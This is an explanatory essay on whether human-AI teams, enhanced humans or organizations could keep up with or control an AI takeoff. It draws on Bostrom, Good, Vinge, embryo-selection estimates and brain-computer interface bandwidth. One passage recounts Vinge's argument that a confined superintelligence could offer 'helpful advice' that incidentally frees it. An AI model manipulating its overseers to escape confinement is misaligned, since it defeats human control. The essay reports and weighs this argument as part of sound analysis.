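# Human-AI Collectives and AI Takeoff

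## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on artificial intelligence use *takeoff* to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. Many of these writers expect people to be bystanders for most of it, since machines could gain speed and memory quickly while a human brain keeps roughly the capacity it has always had. Others doubt this because people usually do hard intellectual work in groups, such as firms, laboratories and professions, which now include AI systems. Such a group might keep pace with machines for longer than any of its human members could alone, or it might fall behind and still decide how quickly AI develops, and towards what.

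The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its vocabulary, and an online reading group worked through it that autumn. A short exchange in the comments under *SRG 4*, the group's session on enhanced brains, brain-computer interfaces and organizations, contains both sides of the dispute. One commenter held that organizations probably can't become much more intelligent than they already are, that enhanced humans have limits too, and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond anything that exists now, though the commenter thought even this chance dubious. Another replied that there is "no upper limit" to how intelligent a team can become if its people work with weak AI that keeps improving, and that such an organization could be the way to keep AI development under control.

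One objection was that, in that case, most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. The defender of teams agreed, but argued that AI alone would have large deficits in several domains, while a human master with an AI servant would perform at human level or better in every domain. The defender also held that the AI's abilities would never be used without human initiative.

This position is more modest than "no upper limit", and better. If the AI in a team improves without limit, so does the team, even if its people do nothing, so the lack of an upper limit is no evidence that the people contribute. The defender needs the people to keep adding something, which depends on how long the gaps in the AI's abilities last.

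### Collectives and augmented individuals

A *human-AI collective* is a group of people and AI systems whose joint output depends on both. The smallest is one person with an AI assistant, such as a programmer who asks a coding tool for a function, runs it, finds a bug and asks again. Larger ones include laboratories and whole economies. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* uses the hospital as an example of a purely human group that outperforms any one member, because it can perform more kinds of procedures than anyone who works there. If its radiologists start using AI software that flags suspicious scans, the hospital becomes a human-AI collective.

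An *AI-only collective* is a group of AI agents that divide and combine work without people. For example, one agent might write code, another test it and a third merge it into a product, with no person reading the result. These groups matter more to the argument than the 2014 commenters allowed, because copies of an AI system may also gain whatever people gain by dividing up their work. So the fair comparison for a mixed team is an AI-only collective, not a single AI system.

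Two more terms follow from the rejoinder about where the intelligence comes from. *Synergy* means that a human-AI group outperforms both its people alone and its AI alone. If the group outperforms its people but not its AI, the AI has helped the people, but there is no synergy. *Human obsolescence* is the point at which adding people to an AI system no longer improves its results. The sceptics in effect predict that this point will come before superintelligence or soon after it.

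*Human augmentation*, by contrast, means raising the cognitive ability of individual people by genetic, medical or brain-interface methods. A *brain-computer interface* is a device that passes signals directly between a nervous system and a computer. In these terms, a lawyer who uses a chatbot belongs to a collective, while a lawyer with a brain implant is augmented. One participant in *SRG 4* said the physical link may not matter much, because a soldier on a horse had a great military advantage over a soldier on foot without any connection between the rider's nervous system and the horse's. Better software with a better screen might similarly give people a large advantage in thinking without an implant.

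### Bostrom's paths and forms

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He describes five paths to it. Two are digital: artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software). Two work on living brains, through biological enhancement (better nutrition, drugs, selection of embryos) or brain-computer interfaces. The fifth is networks and organizations, which improve through better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling what people know.

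Bostrom doesn't rate the five paths equally. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarizes him as saying that only AI and brain emulation can lead to a fully realized superintelligence. Biological enhancement might reach a weak form by itself, and brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to reach superintelligence, partly because the brain behind the interface has limits. Enhanced people and better organizations also contribute to work on AI and emulation, so even on Bostrom's account a better-organized laboratory matters to the transition, because it may build the machine sooner. The first commenter of 2014 was plainly right to complain that the paths "are not independent".

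*Superintelligence 5*, from the reading group's following week, covers Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster; at a millionfold speed-up, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way people are smarter than other animals. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.

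Bostrom's standard in that last definition is high, because "any cognitive system that exists today" includes Walmart, the South Korean state and the world's scientific community. If the standard were one human being, large organizations would already meet it on many kinds of task, and there would be little left to debate. A claim that human-AI collectives "could be superintelligent" therefore means little until we know which standard the speaker has in mind.

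To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with so many people that 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's caliber would be alive at once, even if only one person in ten billion had such talent. New ideas would appear rapidly. But it isn't clear that genius scales with population. Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and today's much larger and better educated population doesn't seem to have produced proportionally more Newtons. Perhaps earlier scientists already made the easy discoveries, or perhaps the talent exists but institutions fail to recognize it or spread its work. The second explanation is much more favorable to collectives, because institutions can be improved.

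### Two older traditions

Bostrom's list joins two lines of thought that had developed mostly apart. In the older one, the purpose of computers was to make people more capable. In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist who became a founding figure of interactive computing, kept track of what he did in his working hours, and this record was the starting point for *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was poor. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments that had used different measures of the same quantity. He spent hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he had been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was feasible.

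His remedy was a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this from systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do whatever the machine couldn't. The people in such a system, he wrote, are there "more to help than to be helped". The distinction is still useful because two laboratories may employ the same number of people beside the same AI, with people directing the work in one and only doing what the AI can't in the other.

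Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work between people and computers first. He said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group on Air Force research had guessed that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might turn out to be ten or 500.

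Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, took the idea further in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He reasoned that our tools for handling information limit how well we can develop new tools, so improving them should speed up that development. He wanted to improve how both individuals and groups worked. By the mid-1960s his laboratory was using its own system, NLS, while still developing it, which made the researchers part of a feedback loop.

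The statistician I. J. Good described a loop of machine design that people start but are then no longer needed to continue. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, developed this idea into the argument that nearly everyone since has started from. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would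 leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In this loop, now usually called *recursive self-improvement*, AI contributes to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. The term applies whether AI does a tenth of a laboratory's research or all of it, but Good considered only the second case. His argument also has a gap that is important here. His machine surpasses any one person, but designing an advanced computer takes thousands of people across an industry, and a machine that surpasses each of them may not surpass all of them working together.

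A participant in *SRG 4* tested Good's argument by replacing "machine" with "person". In that version, an ultraintelligent person could improve people, and so would be the last invention people need make. One commenter replied that even somebody far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann might master any given field but would lack the time and storage to be an expert in all of them at once. Another imagined a wasp that surpasses all other wasps in every intellectual endeavour but still can't build a simple computing machine. Both replies count against the lone augmented genius, but the first counts much less against a group, because its members can specialize in different fields.

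The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two lines together in a 1993 paper. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

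He called the routes through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, a term that covers both collectives and augmented individuals. He thought these routes were very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and software that treats a working group as a "combination organism". He also thought that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity if administrators couldn't ask the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, for help.

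Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he reported that he could not show this. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than an amplified human one. He was sure only that these routes deserved consideration and might give people more options.

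### Three claims that people run together

When somebody says that human-AI collectives can keep up with AI, the claim may be about capability, about pace or about control.

The claim about capability is that a collective could match a superintelligence. Assessing it requires knowing what level of capability counts as superintelligence, what limits groups run into, and whether the people in the group still contribute once it reaches that level. Suppose a firm has ten thousand employees and a superintelligent AI, and it outperforms every other firm on earth. If it would do equally well without the employees, its success is no evidence that people can keep up.

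The claim about pace is that collectives could change the speed of takeoff, and they might change it in either direction. Better teams of people and AI may build the next system sooner. Equally, AI research may slow to the speed of whatever still needs a person. The *human share* is the part of a body of work, here mainly AI research, that still needs people, and a *bottleneck* is an input so hard to replace that it limits total output however much the other inputs grow. A small human share can be a tight bottleneck. If agents write a month's worth of code overnight and a committee takes three weeks to approve each experiment, the committee sets the pace. (Bostrom's equation for takeoff speed, which divides the effort applied by the difficulty of progress, leaves room for both effects.)

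The claim about control is that collectives could change which systems people build, what those systems aim at and who can stop them. A collective could do this without being as capable as the AI it is steering. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the transition, but insisted that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set its initial conditions. Bostrom's case for enhancing people before powerful AI arrives likewise depends on what wiser people would do before then.

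None of the three implies the others. A laboratory can delay a takeoff because one step needs its staff's approval, even as the staff understand less each month of what they are approving. It can also speed up a takeoff whose result nobody at the laboratory wanted. If a collective matched a superintelligence, it might do so through AI components that its human members no longer directed.

The 2014 reply went from "no upper limit" to "under control" in two sentences. That step assumes, as the phrase "master and servant" implies, that people stay in charge and can tell when the servant is going wrong. Vinge had already argued against a version of this assumption. He wrote that if you were shut in your house, with only a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" over some years of your own time that would incidentally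 set you free. He was arguing against plans to confine a finished superintelligence. His argument has less force when people work beside weaker systems and can still check what they produce, and the commenter had those systems in mind.

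## How far human brains can be augmented

The 2014 commenter who expected little more from organizations also said that enhanced humans have limits, but didn't say what those limits are or how long people would take to reach them. High limits won't help people who need a century to get near them. A modest improvement might be enough if it comes early and enhanced people only have to understand what the machines are doing.

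### The limits of a single brain

Bostrom's version of the argument from biology, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, starts with the brain's parts. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore take at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons in parallel, but some problems can't be divided into parts that run at the same time.

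Signals inside the brain are slow too. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second or less, while electronic processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. Slow signals limit how big a mind can get and still work as a unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, the signal has five milliseconds to travel each way. A nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in that time, so the brain can be at most a ball 60 centimetres across, or about 0.11 cubic metres. By Bostrom's calculation, an electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet.

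A human brain takes up less than 1.5 litres, so it could grow much larger before reaching the 0.11 cubic metres (110 litres) at which slow signals would become the main problem. The skull and the energy supply limit its growth long before that. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is already roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses. A data centre's owner, by contrast, can add processors by putting up another building.

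So genes, drugs or surgery can at best improve a brain of roughly the present size and speed, while engineers can go on enlarging and speeding up computers until they meet physical limits that are very far off. As a claim about ceilings this is hard to fault. It is much weaker as a claim about who is ahead at a given date, because the speed of a component isn't the speed of thought. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, despite their ten-million-fold advantage in cycles. (He also listed what machines gain from copying themselves and sharing memories, but those are advantages of groups of machines.)

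Brain size is also a weak guide to intelligence, since sperm whales have brains five times as large as ours. Chimpanzees have brains less than a third the size of ours, and Bostrom took the gap between ape and human technology as a sign that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences. He used this to argue for expecting a great deal from machines, but it is equally a reason not to dismiss small changes to human brains.

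The small improvements available now mostly repair damage. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, whose participants suspected several causes, including better food, smaller families and less exposure to lead. One participant roughly estimated that falling lead levels added perhaps five points for American teenagers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Further declines added hardly anything because little lead was left to remove, and other gains of this kind also run out once the damage is gone. Bostrom didn't expect much from drugs either, so hopes for large biological improvements depend on genetics.

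### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization usually produces several embryos, and a clinic has to choose which one to transfer to the womb. It can read DNA from each embryo and compute a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents who wanted a cleverer child could then pick the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much they would gain. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

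expected gain = expected maximum of *n* normal draws × spread among sibling embryos × accuracy of the predictor

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is expected to be above their average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and equals 15 IQ points in the whole population.) For ten embryos, the expected maximum is about 1.54. Siblings vary less than strangers because they have the same parents, and Shulman and Bostrom put the spread of their genetic differences at 7.5 points. This assumes that genes account for half the variance in IQ and that half of the genetic variance is between siblings: 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. Accuracy is the correlation, among siblings, between the score and the true genetic value. A perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1, so selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points.

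No predictor is close to perfect. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic's essay, cites a large comparison of siblings, which suggests that even an ideal score of the present type would explain only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. Half of that variance lies between siblings, so the score could use a spread of 15 × √0.07, or about 4 points, compared with 7.5 for a perfect predictor. That gives an accuracy of 0.53 in the formula and reduces the gain to about 6 points. The essay's simulation of 100,000 families gave the same figure. Scores available at the time of the essay explained only 4.9 per cent of the variance, which reduces the accuracy to about 0.31 and the gain to 3.6 points.

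| Embryos to choose from | Perfect predictor (accuracy 1) | Ideal score of the present type (0.53) | Existing score in the critic's essay (0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 12.9 points | 7.5 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Going from ten to a thousand only about doubles it, and the critic considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points for the top-scoring embryo and stressed that the adult's actual IQ could still fall anywhere in a wide range. For comparison, the critic notes that one person's score differs by 8 points on average between two tests taken 30 days apart.

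These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Short tests measure ability with a lot of noise, which no genetic score can predict, so a score may track real ability better than it tracks test results. The strongest commercial claims, which correct for this, are of a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability among siblings. At that correlation, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about seven IQ points, but the seller has kept its method for calculating the score secret, so outsiders can't check the claim.

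However, *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, and that some of this predictive power comes from differences between families. The part of a score that reflects family environment does not help rank embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Scores also predict poorly in populations unlike the ones researchers built them from, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out.

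A fair range for the best of ten is therefore between 2.5 and 7 points, or what one or two decades of the twentieth century added to average scores. A small shift in an average has a large effect at the extremes. Raising the mean from 100 to 106 would more than triple the share of people scoring above 145, from about one in 740 to about one in 215. Science might benefit a good deal from those extra people, but almost all of them would be no cleverer than some people already are, and they would appear only among children whose parents had gone through IVF and used the scores.

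### Repeated selection and editing

Larger gains need more than one round of selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a procedure that Carl Shulman first proposed in 2009. Biologists would pick the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos and select again. No child would be born until the last round, so several generations would fit into a fraction of one human childhood. Each round recombines the chosen genes, which creates new differences to select on. In theory, the gain could reach several standard deviations. If every round added the 6 points expected from an ideal score, eight rounds would add 48 points, a little over three standard deviations.

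That calculation is too simple, since selection gradually uses up genetic variation. The scores also come from studies of ordinary people, and nobody knows how well they would predict the effects of gene combinations that no one has ever had. Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, which would take well over eight rounds.

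Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the child passes the change on to later generations. *Embryo editing* uses data from 2015 to estimate what this might achieve. In that data, the variant with the largest effect was worth just under half an IQ point. Many embryos already carry the better version, so an edit made without checking first would gain about a quarter of a point on average. Gains from several edits add up, but at half a point each, matching perfect selection from ten embryos would take about two dozen successful edits, and more in practice because the remaining variants have smaller effects.

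The editors would also need to know that each variant causes the difference. Large genetic studies often find a marker that merely lies near the responsible DNA, and changing the marker would achieve nothing. Each additional edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome. An alternative that Bostrom called "spell-checking" would remove the harmful mutations that everybody carries. This avoids the search for genes that raise intelligence but needs even more edits.

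Of these techniques, only a single round of selection had reached ordinary clinics by 2026. Companies such as Orchid sold parents embryo scores for schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and other conditions. Medical researchers were unenthusiastic. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined scores for breast cancer risk, advised against routinely choosing embryos by such scores alone. The embryos favoured by the score and by standard grading typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.

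Iterated selection depends on growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but as of 2025 nobody had made a usable human egg or sperm from stem cells. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

The law on selecting and editing embryos varies by country. When Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* covered the results of Karavani and colleagues, British law allowed clinics to screen embryos only for serious diseases, while some other countries had no specific rules. American parents may choose among unedited embryos by any score they like, but since 2015 Congress has used the yearly budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any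 application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Ethicists hadn't settled the question of embryo selection by February 2026, when *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* described the choice as one between prohibition and cautious use.

### A child born in 2028

Even if these procedures worked perfectly, a baby born through any of them would need about twenty years to become a researcher. Whether a child born in 2028, whose parents chose the best of ten embryos, grows up in time depends almost entirely on when powerful AI arrives.

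The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. By the Institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The child is 22 in 2050 and might be starting a doctorate.

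The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI system that could take over all the programming at an AI company. The same child would be an infant at that point, according to the median dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

The two forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI system could write all of a company's code long before it outperformed professionals in every other occupation. But even if superintelligence came ten years after the automated coder, the child would still be at school when the takeoff ended.

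So the argument that biology is too slow isn't really about biology, whose delay hardly changes from one scenario to the next. If AGI came in 2035, the children of 2028 would contribute nothing to the research that led up to it. If it came in 2065, the oldest of them would be 37, with perhaps fifteen years of work behind them. Someone who dismisses genetic enhancement because of the delay is relying on a forecast about AI, and should be about as confident in the dismissal as in the forecast. (The delay is also why some advocates of enhancement want to halt AI development until enhanced people have grown up.)

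The more powerful methods will take longer because they don't exist yet. On the generous assumption that biologists learn to grow human eggs by 2035 and the first child of iterated selection is born in 2037, that child would turn 22 in 2059, nine years after the experts' median. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicted that ordinary selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the fifty years to 2064, and that large effects could build up over several generations. On most AI forecasts, then, only the small gains might arrive in time.

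### Ten bits per second

Brain-computer interfaces can be implanted in adults, so they avoid the twenty-year wait. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth connection that would let people "be symbiotic with AI", because he considers communicating through fingers too slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in effect that fingers already keep up with the brain.

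They measure human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute. That is two words a second and, at five characters a word, ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys suggests, because a reader of English can usually guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that a character of English text carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore:

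2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists do rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

People are not much faster at tasks that don't need their fingers, which suggests that fingers are not the obstacle. Speech at a comfortable pace for an audience carries about 13 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied one for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. The champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits a second, and the champion at memorizing ones and zeros managed about 5. A person who learned at ten bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would take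 in less than four gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister list higher rates for other tasks: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Some of this variation comes from the method, because the result depends on how much of the predictability in language a researcher subtracts. Ten is a round number for a rate between 5 and 50. This range hardly matters for the puzzle that interests Zheng and Meister, because the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and almost none of that affects what a person does.

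Many people object that they experience far more than they can express. Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion. A whole scene looks sharp to us because we can point our eyes at any part of it, but dinner guests who close their eyes remember little of the room. Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can define an information rate for dancing or dreaming.

A more important limitation here is that bits measure how much a person does, not how good it is. A mathematician might think for ten years and produce a five-page proof, which is a rate of almost zero bits a second. So ten bits a second limits how much one person can take in, choose between and pass on, but not the quality of their thought. The limit is most serious when someone has to supervise many machines, because the person's reading speed stays the same however fast the machines write.

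The estimate also complicates the argument from slow neurons. A single neuron in the cortex, firing only a few times a second, transmits about ten bits a second, as much as the whole person, so slow components can't explain that rate. One likely cause is that the brain's central processing handles one item at a time. The retina sends out a million signals in parallel, yet a chess grandmaster considers candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that this goes back to early animals, whose brains had to steer one body along one path towards food. Researchers don't yet know how the brain's circuits impose this restriction, so they don't know how to lift it.

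### What an implant could add

If the limit lies in the middle of the brain, a faster connection at the edge won't remove it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant. The speedcubers give a rough idea of how much time an implant might save. They split their time about equally between studying the cube and turning it, so an implant that turned the cube instantly would about double their speed. That gain would come only once, while the AI on the other end of the connection keeps improving.

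Patients with brain implants still communicate more slowly than a healthy typist. An implant that decodes intended handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. One that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words a minute in 2023, about half the typist's speed, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 78 words a minute the same year. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Davis, announced a speech implant that was more accurate but slower. It correctly decoded about 97 per cent of the words of a man with the nerve disease ALS, at about 32 words a minute.

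These are wonderful results for people who can't move or speak, and *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) argues that withholding such a device from them is not ethically neutral. But they don't settle whether Zheng and Meister are right about healthy people, because a device that is slower than typing can't show whether the brain could go faster. A better test would be whether somebody with an implant can clearly outpace the best typists and speakers.

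Matt Angle has answered them on behalf of the industry. His company, Paradromics, makes high-data-rate implants, so he has a commercial interest in the need for them. His paper *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* works from a rate of 10 to 50 bits a second but argues that fast devices are still worth building, partly because reading a small message may take a lot of data. A traffic camera needs a sharp picture to capture a number plate, even though the plate's characters contain very little information. An implant may similarly have to record a lot of brain activity to find out what its user wants.

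His other reason is that people care about experience as well as output. Someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children's faces again, and a spoken description is a poor substitute. A paralysed person may want to move a robotic arm themselves, not just give it orders. Angle imagines a game in which a player throws a ball at the left hoop for a picture of a cat and at the right hoop for a dog. Each throw expresses one bit, but nobody would play the game in order to express it.

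These are good reasons to build implants, but neither gives people a way to keep up with AI. Angle more or less admits this when he writes that, if the numbers are right, they seem to upend the stories of transcendence through brain-computer interfaces, which assume that input and output are what hold people back. His concession deserves some weight because his company would profit from those stories.

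Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without the ten-bit estimate. Brain surgery can cause infections, bleeding and cognitive decline, and in one study Parkinson's patients with implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency and memory. A patient may accept such risks to regain movement, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return and can get most of an implant's benefits from a desktop computer. Bostrom also doubted that people could download thoughts from one brain to another because, as *SRG 4* summarizes it, each brain represents concepts in its own way.

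The best hope for implants is that they might do some of the thinking themselves, for instance by holding more than the four or five items that human working memory can manage at once. Such a device would get around the limit of a slow brain because it would do more than pass messages to it. Bostrom replied that extra information is useless unless the brain also gets better at making sense of it, a task that involves almost the whole brain. A prosthesis for almost the whole brain would be an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who had one would not need to implant it.

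This is a good reply about the eventual outcome, but it applies less to the years before that, when machines are better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, and a combination might outperform either. That combination doesn't require surgery, though. A programmer with an AI assistant on a screen already has it, and can switch to a better model the day it comes out.

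## How groups come to outperform their members

A programmer with an AI assistant is a very small group, and a group can do things that none of its members could do alone. The firms that make modern processors employ people with ordinary brains, none of whom could design and build a processor alone. They succeed by pooling their employees' judgments, dividing the work and building on knowledge and tools left by earlier workers. So a tight limit on what one brain can do doesn't imply a tight limit on what a group can do. But groups have limits of their own, and groups of machines can use these methods too.

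### Pooling judgments

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest at a livestock fair in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was more accurate than the great majority of individual guesses. Some people guess too high and others too low, so combining the guesses cancels part of the error.

How much cancels depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose there are *n* equally good judges. The error of each has variance σ², which is the average squared error if the judges have no overall bias, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *c*. If *c* is 0, one judge's error gives no clue to another's. If *c* is 1, they all make the same mistake. When we add the errors up, the judges contribute *n*σ² individually and the pairs contribute *n*(*n* − 1)*c*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the average:

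σ²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The first term, σ²*c*, is the error that all the judges share, and it does not shrink as the group grows.

If the correlation between judges' errors is *c* = 0.1, the average of 100 judges has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 times that of one judge, so its typical error (the square root) is about 33 per cent of one person's. With *c* = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, and the typical error is still 71 per cent of one person's. Adding another 900 judges would only reduce the 0.505 to 0.5005. Three judges with *c* = 0.1 have a variance of 0.4, so their average is more accurate than that of a million judges with *c* = 0.5. Three equally good forecasters who think differently would therefore do better than a hundred who have the same training and read the same newspapers.

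Members of real crowds make many of the same errors. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The average person was off by 55 per cent, and the average of all their answers was off by 25 per cent. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that average to be off by only about 3.5 per cent (55 divided by the square root of 241). One jar is weak evidence, but the large gap suggests that most people misjudged the photograph in the same direction.

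Pooling also needs answers that somebody can average or count. Nobody can average a thousand failed proofs into a correct one.

### Dividing the work

For harder problems, groups divide the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, attributes the intelligence of human organizations mainly to people working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialization. Its example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every earlier physics text at hand. Specialization can also reinforce itself, because the time and resources it frees support more people and narrower specialties, which free more time and resources.

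Larger groups are harder to coordinate. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 10 pairs for five people and 595 for thirty-five. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) puts the best size for a live conversation at four to seven people. If five people share a four-minute discussion equally, each can speak for 48 seconds. Thirty-five people would get about seven seconds each, and most would probably stop trying. Organizations deal with this by splitting into teams that report to managers, but every report leaves something out, and the managers at the top have to base their decisions on summaries of summaries.

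A group's ability doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Earlier researchers also took the easier ideas, so the difficulty of coordinating more people probably isn't the main cause. Whatever the cause, people who hope that collectives will keep pace can't rely on the number of members alone.

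### Knowledge that outlives its authors

Groups also store what they learn. Later workers can use a textbook, a piece of software or a court procedure without solving the same problem again or understanding how anyone first solved it. The contributors don't need to meet, or even to be alive at the same time.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of social unit, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations, in what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", and writing, law and bureaucracy turned that knowledge into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what the accounting system did for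 the economy as a whole, and the paper describes that system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

The theory fits the last five thousand years well, because human brains have hardly changed since writing began, while what people can do has changed enormously. It fits primates less well, because the hypothesis that Evans and colleagues cite for them links larger social groups to larger brains. In that case brains and groups grew together, and it is hard to say which drove the other.

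They conclude from this history that the next intelligence explosion will also be social, as eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents. They expect mixed societies that grow like a city, not one giant mind.

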